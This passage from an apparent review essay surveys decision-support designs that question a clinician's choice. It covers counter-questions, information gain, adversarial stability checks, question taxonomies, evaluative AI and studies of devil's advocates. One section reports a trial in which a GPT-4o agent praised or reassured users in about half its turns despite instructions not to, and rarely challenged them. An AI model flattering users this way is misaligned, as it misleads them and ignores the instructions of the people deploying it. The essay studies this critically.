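Under the same rule, a comparison between two answers gives different results depending on which one the user picks and which one the system recommends. Suppose the table links a cold only to a cough, with the same value of 0.7 as for flu. A user who picks a cold when the system has recommended flu gets a confidence of 100%, because the cold's only feature matches perfectly. A user who picks flu when the system has recommended a cold gets 72%, because fever and aches also count. The designers considered a symmetric version but preferred this one because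 it gave them more room to experiment. As a side effect, a vague answer with few known features is hard to criticise.

### What the technical test measured

The designers ran the prototype on its two medical and two legal cases with each of the four possible answers, and repeated this 50 times with new random values in the table. No people took part in this test, but a separate pilot with 20 participants looked at their sense of agency. The designers wanted most weights to fall below 25% without any artificial lowering, the weights to differ clearly between features, and the question to depend on the user's answer.

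The consistency module did best on the first criterion, with about 90% of its weights below the limit. *Falsification Machines* likewise reports the most promising results for comparing the user's answer directly with keywords from the case.

The consistency module did less well on the other criteria. Its weights varied less than the correctness module's. The machine questions the feature with the lowest weight, so if all features have nearly the same weight, its choice is hardly better than picking at random, which the informed control can already do. The consistency module produced a different question for each of the four answers in only one case, the second legal one. The correctness module produced two to four different questions, depending on the case.

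The consistency module's low weights may also have a lot to do with how the designers wrote the cases. Each description includes facts in favour of all four answers, so any answer conflicts with a good part of it. If most findings in a case pointed the same way, the module would probably be more confident in a sensible answer and ask "Are you sure?" more often. The designers offer much the same explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with their formula. If only the features of the user's answer count, facts that support other answers should have no effect.

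Van Eerdt built each medical case around one main symptom, weight loss or a cough, with four illnesses that could cause it. A fifth-year medical student helped him make the cases challenging. A third-year law student helped him simplify two real Dutch criminal cases. In one, a woman with a traumatic past used an illegal gun against two men who were robbing her, and killed one of them. In the other, a group of men caused a driver's death by throwing a large piece of brick from a bridge, while two of the group stayed in their car. The user chooses from four possible sentences, one of which comes from the real judge's decision.

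None of the four cases has a correct answer, and the recommendations were arbitrary. This undermines the test of the correctness module in particular. The module compares a user's answer with the recommendation because a system good enough for use in healthcare should usually be right. In the test, there was no reason to consider the recommendation more correct than the user's answer.

The test shows that a machine can produce and rank varied questions from very little data, as its designers intended, but it can't show that the machine picks good ones. The table values are random, so chance partly determines which feature ends up in the question, and without a correct answer, there is no error to correct. A better test would use closed cases with a confirmed diagnosis, enter the wrong answers doctors actually gave, and count how often the machine picked the fact that should have changed their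 minds.

### No objection when user and software agree

The correctness module cannot reduce overreliance, because when the user accepts the recommendation, the module compares an answer with itself and its confidence is 100%. It can ask a question only when the user has departed from the recommendation, and that question tends to move the user back towards the recommendation, so the module addresses underreliance instead.

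The differential module was supposed to fill this gap with its own diagnosis. But the designers thought that finding the best alternative was outside the project's scope, so they gave the module the system's recommendation instead. In the test, it therefore produced the same scores as the correctness module and also could not raise an objection when the user and the system agreed.

There seems to be a simple fix. The table already contains the other three answers to each case, so the machine could find which of them best fits the facts and ask about the feature that most clearly separates it from the user's answer. If a doctor has accepted flu, for example, the best alternative might be an illness with a cough and aches but no fever. This would require no new data, but it would only work for answers in the table.

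For now, only the consistency module addresses overreliance. The designers recommend combining modules, which makes sense as long as the combination does not weaken this module's objections too much. If the machine averaged the consistency module's weight of 10%, a strong objection, with the correctness module's 100%, the result would be 55%, a weak objection. Averaging would therefore suppress objections exactly when the user had accepted the recommendation. Taking the lowest weight avoids this by keeping the result at 10%.

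The consistency module can also use only what is in the case description. If nobody has asked the child with abdominal pain about school, the module has no fact about school to compare with the diagnosis. The module that comes closest to addressing overreliance therefore cannot generate the group's own example of a good counter-question.

### Weak, strong and missing evidence

Haselager and colleagues propose a machine that would question a physician's decision about how to treat chronic low back pain. It would look for the weakest evidence for that decision, the strongest evidence for an alternative, and missing evidence that would have made a significant difference, such as the result of a test that nobody has done.

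They do not apply this scheme to the man whose spinal stenosis the surgeon missed, but his case suggests how it might work. He was taking morphine, felt depressed and could not work. He had trouble walking upright, tended to lean forward, and found walking downhill harder than uphill. The weakest evidence for sending him to the combined programme might have been his low mood, since a year of severe pain can depress anyone, whatever the cause. The strongest evidence for surgery might have been the way he walked and the leg pain it caused. The missing evidence was the scan that later confirmed the stenosis.

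Haselager and colleagues plan to rank the candidates with a probabilistic model and focus on observations with high information gain, the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question can be measured in bits with the formula −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". The uncertainty is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain.

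Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of stenosis, which amounts to 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and a scan gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. The scan would be positive for 26% of such patients, raising their chance of stenosis to 69%, and negative for the other 74%, lowering theirs to about 3%. On average, 0.36 bits of uncertainty would remain, so the expected information gain is also about 0.36 bits. Asking about a symptom that is equally common with and without stenosis would provide no information about whether the patient has it, even if the symptom was prominent in the patient's story.

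This is a better guide than the first prototype's similarity score because it measures how much an answer is likely to change the diagnosis. On its own, though, it ignores how much harm a wrong diagnosis could cause. If a patient is equally likely to have a cold or flu, finding out which gains one bit. If the patient also has a 1% chance of a fatal disease, the uncertainty about that is only 0.08 bits, so no question about it can gain more than that on average. Most doctors would still rather rule out the fatal disease. Haselager and colleagues' third criterion partly solves this, since it concerns evidence that would have affected the decision. A designer could also weight each question by the harm that a wrong decision would cause.

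More basically, a model can only calculate information gain for possibilities it includes. The Nijmegen back pain tool uses patient questionnaires and the results of earlier treatments to estimate how likely a patient is to be doing well a year after surgery, after the combined programme, or without specialist treatment, but it does not diagnose. A falsification machine that used only the same data could point to an influential questionnaire answer, but it would have no basis for suggesting a scan for stenosis. Haselager and colleagues concede that the tool can't deal adequately with lesser-known cases for which there is little or no data. Their own machine would share this limitation unless someone gave it additional medical knowledge.

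Haselager and colleagues agree that, ideally, the decision-support system would have recommended surgery for this patient in the first place. Counter-questions could still be useful if the system had that knowledge, because a possibility can be too unlikely to change a recommendation and still be worth asking about. With a 10% chance of stenosis, the combined programme might remain the best treatment on the available evidence, while a scan might be well worth doing. A recommendation that names only the best treatment would not mention the scan, but a counter-question can lead the decision-maker to consider it.

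An early question could matter a great deal for back pain patients. Haselager and colleagues report that orthopaedic surgeons often see poor results from surgery, which may bias them against it, and that a poor prediction from the tool strengthens this bias. Patients on the non-surgical route are hard to redirect because they see physician assistants, who know less about when surgery is appropriate.

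Haselager and colleagues described a machine that did not yet exist, and the group's later back pain prototype is more modest. Its questions draw on the patient's data, the treatment prognosis, and explanations such as how much each feature contributed to that prognosis (Fischer, 2026, *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning*). *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) similarly includes questions that have people reflect on the recommendation and the data as well as on their own decision. Questions based on this information can help a clinician notice that a prediction gave too much weight to an old operation, but they are less likely to lead to a test that nobody has ordered.

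### Searching for a value that would change the answer

*A bi-directional adversarial explainability for decision support* (Goldberg, Pinsky and Galitsky, 2021) describes software that sits between an expert and a machine-learning model. The software checks whether small errors in the information the expert has entered could change the model's answer. If so, it asks the expert about the value most likely to affect it.

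In the simplest example, a zoo visitor sees an animal from a distance and decides it is a wolf. The visitor estimates that it is 115 cm long (possibly 100 to 130) and 70 cm high (possibly 55 to 85), and its tail seems to hang down. The model would classify the animal as a coyote if it were only 100 cm long and 55 cm high, which would require two errors by the visitor, and as a greyhound if its tail were straight, which would require only one. The software therefore asks about the tail.

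The model assigns a confidence f(answer, x) to each answer, given a set of values x. The software searches within the range of possible error for values at which f(another answer, x) is greater than f(the expert's answer, x). If the expert has marked some values as especially important to the decision, the software varies only those, because Goldberg and colleagues consider them the most likely to reflect the expert's bias. If it finds several ways to change the answer, it chooses the one that alters the fewest values.

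The software also needs a way to compare values that have no common unit, such as a degree of temperature and a step from "moderate" to "strong" headache. Goldberg and colleagues convert both to a scale that runs from normal through abnormal to strongly deviant, with boundaries that experts set for each diagnosis. A temperature of 100.6 °F (38.1 °C), for example, is abnormal on the general scale but normal for someone with flu, so it fits that diagnosis.

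In their medical example, a physician diagnoses flu, citing the patient's temperature, strong headache and strong chest discomfort. The model also predicts flu at first. It would predict a cold if the headache and chest discomfort were only moderate, whereas predicting an allergy would require changes to at least five values. The software asks the physician to confirm the chest discomfort, and the physician changes it from strong to mild but keeps the diagnosis. The software only then reveals that the model favours a cold, and explains that flu would normally come with a higher temperature, such as 101.5 °F. The physician can change the diagnosis to a cold or stay with flu.

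Goldberg and colleagues hold back the model's answer at first so that the expert doesn't adopt it without thinking. If a question leads the expert to change their own answer, the check starts again, but the researchers limit the number of rounds to avoid putting too much pressure on the expert. Once the model's answer appears, the expert can question the model by changing values and seeing when its answer changes. The zoo visitor does this by asking what would happen if the tail were down and the animal slower.

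This method improves on the prototype's correctness module because it can raise a question even when the expert and the model agree. Their agreement is fragile if it depends on one uncertain observation, and the software can find that observation. In this design the expert has not yet seen a recommendation, but a falsification machine could run the same check after someone had accepted one. For example, if a doctor and the system had both settled on flu, and that diagnosis depended on how bad the patient's headache was, the machine would ask about the headache.

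The largest mismatch may not be the most fragile value. In the earlier example, the patient's missing fever was the largest mismatch with flu. But if a nurse measured the temperature with a reliable thermometer, there is little point in questioning the reading, and the stability check would probably skip it and choose something vaguer, such as the severity of the aches. A good machine would need both kinds of question, because a doctor can overlook a reliable fact or rely on an uncertain one.

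Goldberg and colleagues ask about values that would lead the expert towards the model's answer. They deliberately create a conflict between the expert and the model because they believe it helps people decide well. An expert who worked with the software for a while could learn to guess the hidden answer from its questions. The Nijmegen group wants to avoid steering users towards the recommendation, so it would have to adapt the method, for example by sometimes asking about values that could lead away from the model's answer.

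#### Evidence for the stability check

Only one of the three studies that Goldberg and colleagues report used the stability check with people making real decisions. It involved Dinar-2, a system for children's air-ambulance services that went into use in Yekaterinburg, Russia, in 1989. Doctors in distant clinics described their patients by phone or other remote means, and could make a child's condition sound more or less serious than it was. The system gave each subjective description a range of possible values and checked whether the proposed diagnosis held throughout that range. If it did not, the system prompted the user for clarification.

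Thirty-nine emergency centres in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus adopted Dinar-2. In 2017 it helped to assess 537 cases at a hospital in the Sverdlovsk region, and in 131 of these a remote consultation was enough, so no air ambulance had to fly. The system's long use suggests that doctors can tolerate such questions for years. Goldberg and colleagues also take it as confirmation that the approach works, but there was no comparison with doctors who worked without the system, and much of the benefit may have come from the remote consultation itself.

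In another study, students listened to ten-second fragments of songs, chose one of four bands, saw a computer's choice and then gave a final answer. The computer did not search for fragile values or ask about them, so this is only indirect evidence. But in 76 cases, 2.8% of the total, students settled on a band that neither they nor the computer had first chosen. They did this more often when the computer was wrong (6.6%) than when it was right (1.5%), and in 40 of the 45 cases in which the computer was wrong, their new answer was correct. Disagreement can apparently lead people to an answer that nobody has proposed, which is the purpose of a counter-question.

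The remaining study used one question-answering program to correct another, without a human decision-maker. Goldberg and colleagues say their experiments do not prove that making a preliminary decision helps. They also warn that their procedure takes time, and that when the model is more accurate than the expert, the expert's ambition could lead to worse decisions than the model would make alone.

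The stability check also relies on the model to determine when an answer would change, a limit that more accurate measurements would not remove. If the model is wrong by a wide margin, small changes in the data will not change its answer, and the software will treat a bad answer as secure. For example, a model trained on records in which surgeons rarely considered stenosis might recommend the non-surgical programme for nearly every combination of questionnaire answers, and a stability check based on that model would raise no questions.

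The first prototype's table is crude, but people compiled it separately from the recommendation, so it need not contain the same mistakes as the decision-support system. A falsification machine for real clinics would probably work best if it drew at least some of its questions from a separate source, such as clinical guidelines, even if that source were less accurate overall than the system it checks.

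## How the question is worded

The wording of a question determines how much work it leaves to the decision-maker. Suppose a doctor has diagnosed flu in a patient without a fever. "Are you sure?" gives her nothing specific to check, so if she is confident she can say yes and move on. "Did you consider the patient's temperature?" names a fact she can look up. "What are you taking for granted?" leaves her to find the weak point herself. That takes the most effort, and she may not find it, but she could also notice something the machine has no data about, such as a test nobody has ordered.

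In *Questions* (2025), Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues prefer open wording because people might overlook a yes-or-no question or treat it as a box to tick. Yet a doctor could answer 16 of the paper's 30 medical examples with a yes or no. That isn't necessarily a fault. A doctor who doesn't know the answer to "Has the child had a fever?" has to ask the parents, but she could answer "Why did you choose flu?" at length without learning anything new.

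### Ten types of question

The Nijmegen group developed that paper into *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, which lists ten things a question can be about. It combines two older lists, including Richard Paul's classification of Socratic questions, which helps teachers probe students' thinking. Paul's classification sorts questions by the part of a person's reasoning they address, such as purpose, information, assumptions or consequences.

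In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller introduced a bank of more than 50 questions that users ask about AI systems. They started from the available methods for explaining a model's output and worked out which user questions each method could answer. For example, a list of the features that most influenced a prediction can answer a user's question about why the system made it.

Paul's list covers thinking in general but not software, while the question bank has little about the person who decides. Fischer and colleagues matched related items from the two lists to get their ten types. They also used Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of learning goals in education, to argue that questions should make people analyse, evaluate or create something rather than recall facts.

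The examples below follow the group's own, with some placeholders filled in and some wordings shortened.

| What the question is about | Medical example | What the software can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Case information | When did the patient have the earlier operation? | The patient's record |
| Relevance of the data | Is the patient's age relevant in this case? | How much each feature contributed to the prediction |
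| The dataset behind the model | Did you consider physical fitness, which the model leaves out? | A description of the training data |
| The step from data to recommendation | Which findings contradict the diagnosis? | How much each feature contributed to the prediction |
| Alternatives | How do you distinguish between flu and a cold? | Other possible diagnoses |
| The decision-maker's assumptions | What are you taking for granted? | Common biases, or nothing specific to the case |
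| Preferences of the people affected | Does the patient have a strong preference for surgery? | The patient's values and wishes |
| Consequences | Could surgery have unintended consequences? | Known limitations of the model |
| Changes that might help | Could the patient stop smoking before surgery? | Which changes in the data would alter the prediction |
| Behaviour of the model | Would you suggest the same treatment if the patient were five years older? | The thresholds at which the prediction changes |

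Only some of these questions directly challenge the chosen answer, such as which findings contradict the diagnosis or how to tell flu from a cold. A question about when an operation took place only clarifies the record, although the answer may count against the choice.

Some questions about the model are also hard for a doctor to answer. One example in *Questions* is whether the model is up to date, which few users could know. Fischer and colleagues themselves say decision-makers should not have to assess the system's performance, because this would unfairly shift responsibility to them from developers and regulators.

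### Turning an explanation into a question

The question bank matches a user's question to a suitable explanation. Fischer and colleagues do the reverse and use the explanation to question the user. Suppose a system recommends surgery, and an explanation method finds that the patient's age contributed most to the recommendation. An ordinary interface would tell the clinician this, while a falsification machine could ask whether age matters for this particular patient. If different explanation methods rank the features differently, the machine could also ask which of two features matters more. These methods show which features influenced the prediction, but the clinician needs medical knowledge to judge whether they should have.

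The group's back pain prototype uses a more elaborate method for one of its five questions. The clinician selects a treatment and says whether its predicted effectiveness should go up or down. The software then calculates predictions for every combination of the patient's features and looks for the smallest change in the data that has the largest effect. In an example from Fischer and colleagues, surgery has a predicted effectiveness of 23.4%, which would rise to 46.3% if the patient expected to recover. The prototype therefore asks whether it is possible to change that expectation.

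The question might start a useful conversation with the patient, but its wording treats a statistical association as a cause. Patients who expect to recover may do better because they are less ill and know it. If so, talking a pessimistic patient into optimism would not produce the nearly doubled chance of success seen in optimistic patients. Asking why the patient doesn't expect to recover would be safer, and might reveal a reason that isn't in the data.

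Most of the prototype's questions come with a short note explaining why the question matters. An orthopaedic surgeon had suggested to the group that a brief reason could motivate people to engage with each question. The notes probably help, but they also bring back some of the problems of explanations. For example, the question about when an earlier operation took place comes with a statement that previous operations reduce the effect of surgery by 15% to 25%, and a clinician could easily remember the percentage and forget the question.

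### What experts thought of the questions

The surgeon and a senior researcher in orthopaedics, both already working with the group, commented on the taxonomy in 30-minute online meetings. They saw no obvious gaps in the first version. They said that questions could help physicians re-examine their first impressions, for instance after a day of similar cases or after seeing a system's recommendation. They also warned that questions should help people without irritating them.

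To find out whether the taxonomy would work outside medicine, the group talked to three education researchers, one of whom also taught at a primary school. They discussed dashboards that track pupils' progress and recommend exercises to teachers. The researchers expected questions to help teachers interpret this information and consider things the dashboards don't record. When the group later showed sample questions to 12 people at a lab meeting, one said the questions were very close to what teachers already ask themselves.

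That remark suggests the questions are realistic, but a question people already ask themselves adds little. The spine specialists who saw the back pain prototype made the same objection. According to Fischer and colleagues, the specialists wanted questions that fit the context, cover factors outside their standard reasoning, and are not too demanding. They also wanted questions they could answer and act on. The 2025 papers set a looser standard, under which a question may have no direct answer and only lead to further questions. Such questions may suit a classroom discussion better than a busy clinic.

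Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that none of these conversations was used to measure how the questions affected decisions. They consider accuracy too narrow a measure, and their group has since proposed a questionnaire with items such as whether the system helped the person compare options. The group has not yet validated the questionnaire, and people can believe that a question made them think when it had no effect.

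### Questions compared with statements

The most direct evidence for using questions comes from outside the group. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether the reasoning in short statements was logically valid. People recognised flawed reasoning significantly more often when they got AI feedback as questions than when they got ordinary AI explanations or no feedback.

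Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives one of the items, a claim that violent video games cause aggression, based on one player having stabbed another after losing a game. When people read this as a statement, 50% accepted the logic, but when the AI asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games will be aggressive, 70% spotted the faulty generalisation. These figures are for a single item, so the average effect may well have been different.

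The word "anyone" in this example's question draws attention to the flaw, and that hint may have helped as much as the question form.

Applying the result to medicine raises a further problem. Fischer and colleagues illustrate the approach by turning the claim that a patient's headache means they have flu into a question about whether flu follows from a headache. The answer is always no, because many other things cause headaches. That is enough to reject the argument in a logic exercise, but in a diagnosis a headache only makes flu more or less likely, so the question would cast the same doubt on a correct diagnosis as on a wrong one. It would be more useful to ask whether the headache fits flu better than it fits the most plausible alternative.

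### Leading questions

Fischer and colleagues warn that a leading question, which suggests its own answer, could steer a decision-maker towards a bad decision. Tone matters too. In the earlier paper, they contrast "Can you check for symptom x?", which they consider more imposing, with the more suggestive "Have you checked for other symptoms?"

A counter-question has to point to something, so it cannot be completely neutral, but it can leave open what the person will find. "Has the child had a fever?" does this, while "Isn't flu unlikely without a fever?" already contains the conclusion. A simple test would be to show people the questions without the cases and ask them to guess which answer the machine favours. If they usually guessed correctly, the questions would be leading.

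Questions that pass this test can still influence how people think. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) recruited 128 people facing a big decision in their own lives, such as whether to change jobs, buy a home or have a child. Participants first wrote down their thoughts alone, then answered a chatbot's questions for at least ten turns. The study's two chatbots used the same language model, and both were instructed to ask neutral, non-leading questions and not to introduce new viewpoints.

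The adaptive chatbot sorted each person's thoughts into feelings and values, outside circumstances, and past experience. It gave every thought one point, plus another for each supporting detail. Someone who mentioned three thoughts about money, each with two details, and one feeling with no detail would score nine for circumstances and one for feelings. The chatbot then either asked about a neglected category or asked the person to expand on a thought with little detail. The ordinary chatbot had the same goals and access to the same conversation, but did no scoring.

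People who talked with the ordinary chatbot drifted towards analytical language, even if they had started out writing mostly about emotions. Those who talked with the adaptive chatbot used less analytical language (by about half a standard deviation) and somewhat more emotional and intuitive language. Of the adaptive chatbot's users, 72% said the questions helped them integrate "head, heart, and gut", compared with 44% of the ordinary chatbot's users. About the same share of each group said the questions helped them elaborate on their thoughts.

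Some of this is unsurprising, since people asked about their emotions will use more emotional words. The researchers also didn't ask participants to make a decision, so the study doesn't show whether either chatbot led to better choices. But the ordinary chatbot apparently changed what people paid attention to without recommending anything. A falsification machine that only asked about test results could likewise draw a doctor's attention away from what the patient wants, even if each question was fair.

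### Questions written by language models

Both 2025 papers advised against using language models to write the questions. Fischer and colleagues feared the output could be irrelevant, unreliable or leading, and wanted designers to write the questions with experts. The earlier paper added that people may rely too much on a chatbot's information because the chatbot seems to care about them.

The questions in Fischer and colleagues' back pain prototype are predefined. By March 2026 they were trying out a language model, because they wanted a more flexible method that would also work for other decisions. They start with the decision-support system's prediction and use LIME to estimate how much each feature counted for or against it. They then pass the results to a language model on a local computer. In one example, the prompt lists the features on both sides, with an instruction to write a question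 about why the decision-maker would choose this option despite the reasons against it. The resulting question is why a clinician would prefer conservative care (treatment without surgery) given concerns about the patient's expected recovery, an earlier operation and neuromuscular conditions.

This counter-question is based on the patient's data, but it is leading. The prompt includes the features that favour conservative care, but the question mentions only those against it. A machine that did this for every recommendation would push people away from the system's advice whether or not the advice was right, which the group wants to avoid. It would be fairer to ask about the evidence for and against each of the two most promising treatments, though that would take longer to answer.

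A few of the generated questions also mentioned information that was not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels. Fischer and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by letting the model retrieve medical knowledge from other sources. A simpler safeguard would be to reject any question that names a feature missing from the explanation, but this would also block questions about evidence that nobody has collected, such as a scan for spinal stenosis, which may be the most valuable ones. Someone with medical knowledge would have to decide whether an unexpected question was a mistake or a good idea.

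*Reflecting in the Reflection* (2026) describes a system for teachers that includes this kind of human check. One language model drafts a question for students to reflect on, and another uses a Socratic framework to generate guiding questions about it. After several rounds of revision, the teacher accepts the question, edits it or adds constraints for another attempt. A hospital could hardly have an expert review each question before a doctor sees it, but experts could approve a large stock of questions in advance.

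### A trial of a questioning agent

Language models can also fail in the opposite way, by being too agreeable to challenge anyone. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) found this in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, which examined the conversations from a randomised trial on career choices. The trial did not involve a decision-support system, so it is only indirect evidence about falsification machines.

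Researchers randomly assigned young adults in the United States to work through four activities on four days, either in conversation with an agent based on the language model GPT-4o or by answering nearly identical questions in an online survey. The participants chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for overcoming it, planned three steps, and imagined their future selves. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample, 224 of whom completed it.

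In the national sample, people who had used the agent were less committed to their career plans afterwards than those who had used the survey. They had also explored their plans in less depth, had slightly more doubts about them, and reported a weaker sense of purpose and meaning in life. But they were more flexible about their careers, and a month later they had explored a wider range of options. All of these differences were small (standardised effects between 0.04 and 0.13), and the researchers had not preregistered doubt as an outcome.

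Because use of the agent was randomly assigned, these differences probably result from the format, but the trial can't show which part of the format caused them. They may not all be bad, since a falsification machine is supposed to create some doubt before a decision is final. The loss of depth is more worrying, because the ability to ask follow-up questions is the main advantage a conversation has over a form.

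#### What the agent did with its instructions

Nepal and colleagues classified all 17,930 turns in the conversations. Two people coded a sample of 200, and language models that agreed well enough with them coded the rest. A turn counted as a challenge if it raised a doubt, tension or counterpoint that the participant had not mentioned, which is close to the definition of a counter-question. In the national study, the agent had instructions to ask "gently challenging follow-up questions", but it challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns (about 83 of 6,935), and 55% of participants never received a challenge.

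The instructions in the student study did not ask for challenges, and the rate of challenges was 1.1%. Asking for them in the other study therefore seems to have had no effect, although the two studies also had different participants. The human coders agreed less about challenges than about anything else they coded, so the exact rates are uncertain, but challenges were clearly rare.

In the national study, the agent praised or reassured people in 52% of its turns, despite an instruction not to validate everything automatically. It followed a limit of two sentences per reply more reliably, keeping to it 72% of the time. Nepal and colleagues recommend writing instructions that designers can check against the transcripts, and then checking them. For challenges, they suggest a separate model whose only job is to produce one counterpoint per session. A falsification machine that fills in fixed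 templates avoids the problem because it displays the question every time. GPT-4o was more than a year old when the national study ran in late 2025. Newer models may challenge people more often, but a designer would have to count the challenges to be sure.

#### Repeated demands for a decision

Nepal and colleagues also looked for links between the agent's behaviour and how people felt at the end. These correlations are among people who all used the agent, so random assignment doesn't rule out other explanations for them.

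The agent in the national study asked each participant to commit to a choice about ten times on average. In 15% of their replies, participants did not commit, for instance because they wanted to combine two options or didn't know. The agent then almost always asked again. Just over half of these exchanges ended in commitments, but participants worded them about half a point less firmly on a five-point scale than their other commitments. The survey asked for each decision only once and accepted whatever people wrote.

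Participants who received more demands for a decision reported more doubt about their plans at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt (a standardised effect of 0.25 among 107 people). The agent's praise, which varied widely between participants, had no reliable link to any outcome.

The demands may have caused the doubt, but the reverse is also plausible. The agent repeated its question when someone hesitated, so indecisive people received more demands, and they might have ended up doubtful anyway. The link was the only one of 32 that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and it was weaker and not significant in the smaller student study. Nepal and colleagues had also predicted that people under more pressure would keep more career options open and feel more torn by other people's advice, but neither prediction was confirmed. They therefore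 call decision pressure a candidate explanation, not a proven cause.

An experiment could measure the effect of repeating a question by randomly varying whether the agent repeats it. Until then, a falsification machine can ask once and accept "I'm keeping my answer" as a reply, with little downside.

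## Giving counter-arguments instead of questions

Software could tell a doctor considering a flu diagnosis that flu usually causes a fever and that this patient has none, instead of asking whether the patient has had one. The counter-argument saves her the work of finding the weak point. But it gives her another machine's opinion to accept or reject, and a falsification machine is supposed to make her rely less on such opinions.

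### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Lord, Lepper and Preston tested ways to make people question their own views. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment conflicting evidence about whether it deters murder. People tend to be more critical of evidence that goes against their views. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did less to correct this than having them ask, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. A second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, had a similar result.

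The researchers prompted this strategy either with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. Both methods worked better than the appeal to fairness, which suggests that the content of a prompt matters more than whether it is a question. A falsification machine that asks "Are you sure?" is closer to the appeal to fairness than to either of these methods.

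Management researchers have run many experiments in which people received an expert's plan either alone or with a critique by a "devil's advocate", whose job is to argue against it. This closely resembles a falsification machine, since the plan stays in place and someone else challenges it. Schwenk (1990) pooled these experiments and concluded that the critique improved decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that used a devil's advocate with groups that simply sought consensus. The devil's advocate led to better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were more willing to keep working together.

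Most of these advocates were playing a role. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that a person who sincerely disagreed stimulated others' thinking more than any of three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. Software that objects to every decision is an assigned advocate, so users may discount its objections. If it objected only when its model rated another answer higher, users would take its objections more seriously, but each objection would then amount to a second recommendation.

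### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that decision-support software leave out the recommendation. Miller describes two hypothetical friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. Miller calls decision support that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". When he surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

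His example is a tool that narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the tool lists the findings for that diagnosis, such as the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding, and the findings against it, such as the lesion's asymmetric shape. The doctor can then examine melanoma in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents working software of this kind for images of skin cancer.

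With a falsification machine, the doctor sees a recommendation, makes a choice and then faces an objection she did not request. With evaluative AI, she starts from a diagnosis she is considering, looks at the evidence, and can then move on to another diagnosis. She can't anchor on a recommendation, but she also loses the benefit of one that is usually right. Because she chooses what to examine, she may never look at the evidence for a diagnosis she has already dismissed.

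Some of the research that Miller cites fits a falsification machine at least as well. Rudolph studied trainee anaesthetists and found that those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A falsification machine is meant to prompt the same sequence, although the user's first conclusion may have come from a computer.

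Miller intends evaluative AI for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. He acknowledges that people may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce their mental effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier.

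#### Calculating the evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate how strongly each feature counts for or against an answer with a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | answer) / P(feature | any other answer)]

The result is positive if the feature is more common with this answer than with the others, and negative if it is less common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of patients with flu have no fever, compared with 80% of patients with other illnesses. The missing fever has a weight of log (0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If 70% of flu patients and 50% of the others have a cough, the cough has a weight of log (0.7/0.5), or 0.34. The total is −1.05. If flu was initially as likely as all the other illnesses combined, its probability is now about 26%.

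A falsification machine could use the same calculation to decide to ask about the missing fever. Unlike the similarity score in the Nijmegen group's first prototype, the measure compares flu with the alternatives. However, adding the weights assumes that the features are independent, so two symptoms that usually occur together would count twice. Le and colleagues also let the decision-maker reduce the weight of an irrelevant feature, such as dense hair in a photograph of a skin lesion.

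*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) arranges the evidence as a network. Symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. Users can add evidence or dispute the weight of a piece of evidence. The system may also rank the diagnoses to express its "preferences" rather than to make a decision, but a hurried doctor might well treat the top one as a recommendation.

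### Tests of evaluative AI

In the newest test, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group worked alone. Three groups received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. One of these saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation, and the third could explore alternative interpretations. A fifth group explored the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the fifth group was slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

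Benk and Miller were more interested in how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Suppose one person spots 60% of the themes that are present and wrongly reports a theme in 20% of the sets without one, while another spots 80% and wrongly reports one in 40%. If half the sets contain the theme, both are right 70% of the time, but the second has a lower threshold for saying yes. Signal detection theory expresses this threshold as a "criterion", which is 0.29 for the first person and −0.29 for the second.

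All three groups with recommendations had lower thresholds than people working alone, by between 0.19 and 0.34. Without a recommendation, the difference was only 0.09 and not significant. However, the thresholds with a bare recommendation and with no recommendation differed by only 0.10, which could easily be chance. Benk and Miller call the lowered threshold a "hidden bias" because accuracy alone would not reveal it. Whether it is harmful depends on which error is worse. The estimated baseline was a very cautious 1.16, so even the largest shift left people more inclined to miss a theme than to report one that wasn't there.

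The group most relevant to a falsification machine received a recommendation and could explore alternatives. Its threshold fell by 0.21, about as much as when people received only the recommendation. Giving people a way to question advice may therefore not undo its influence, though a falsification machine would present them with an objection instead of leaving them to explore on their own.

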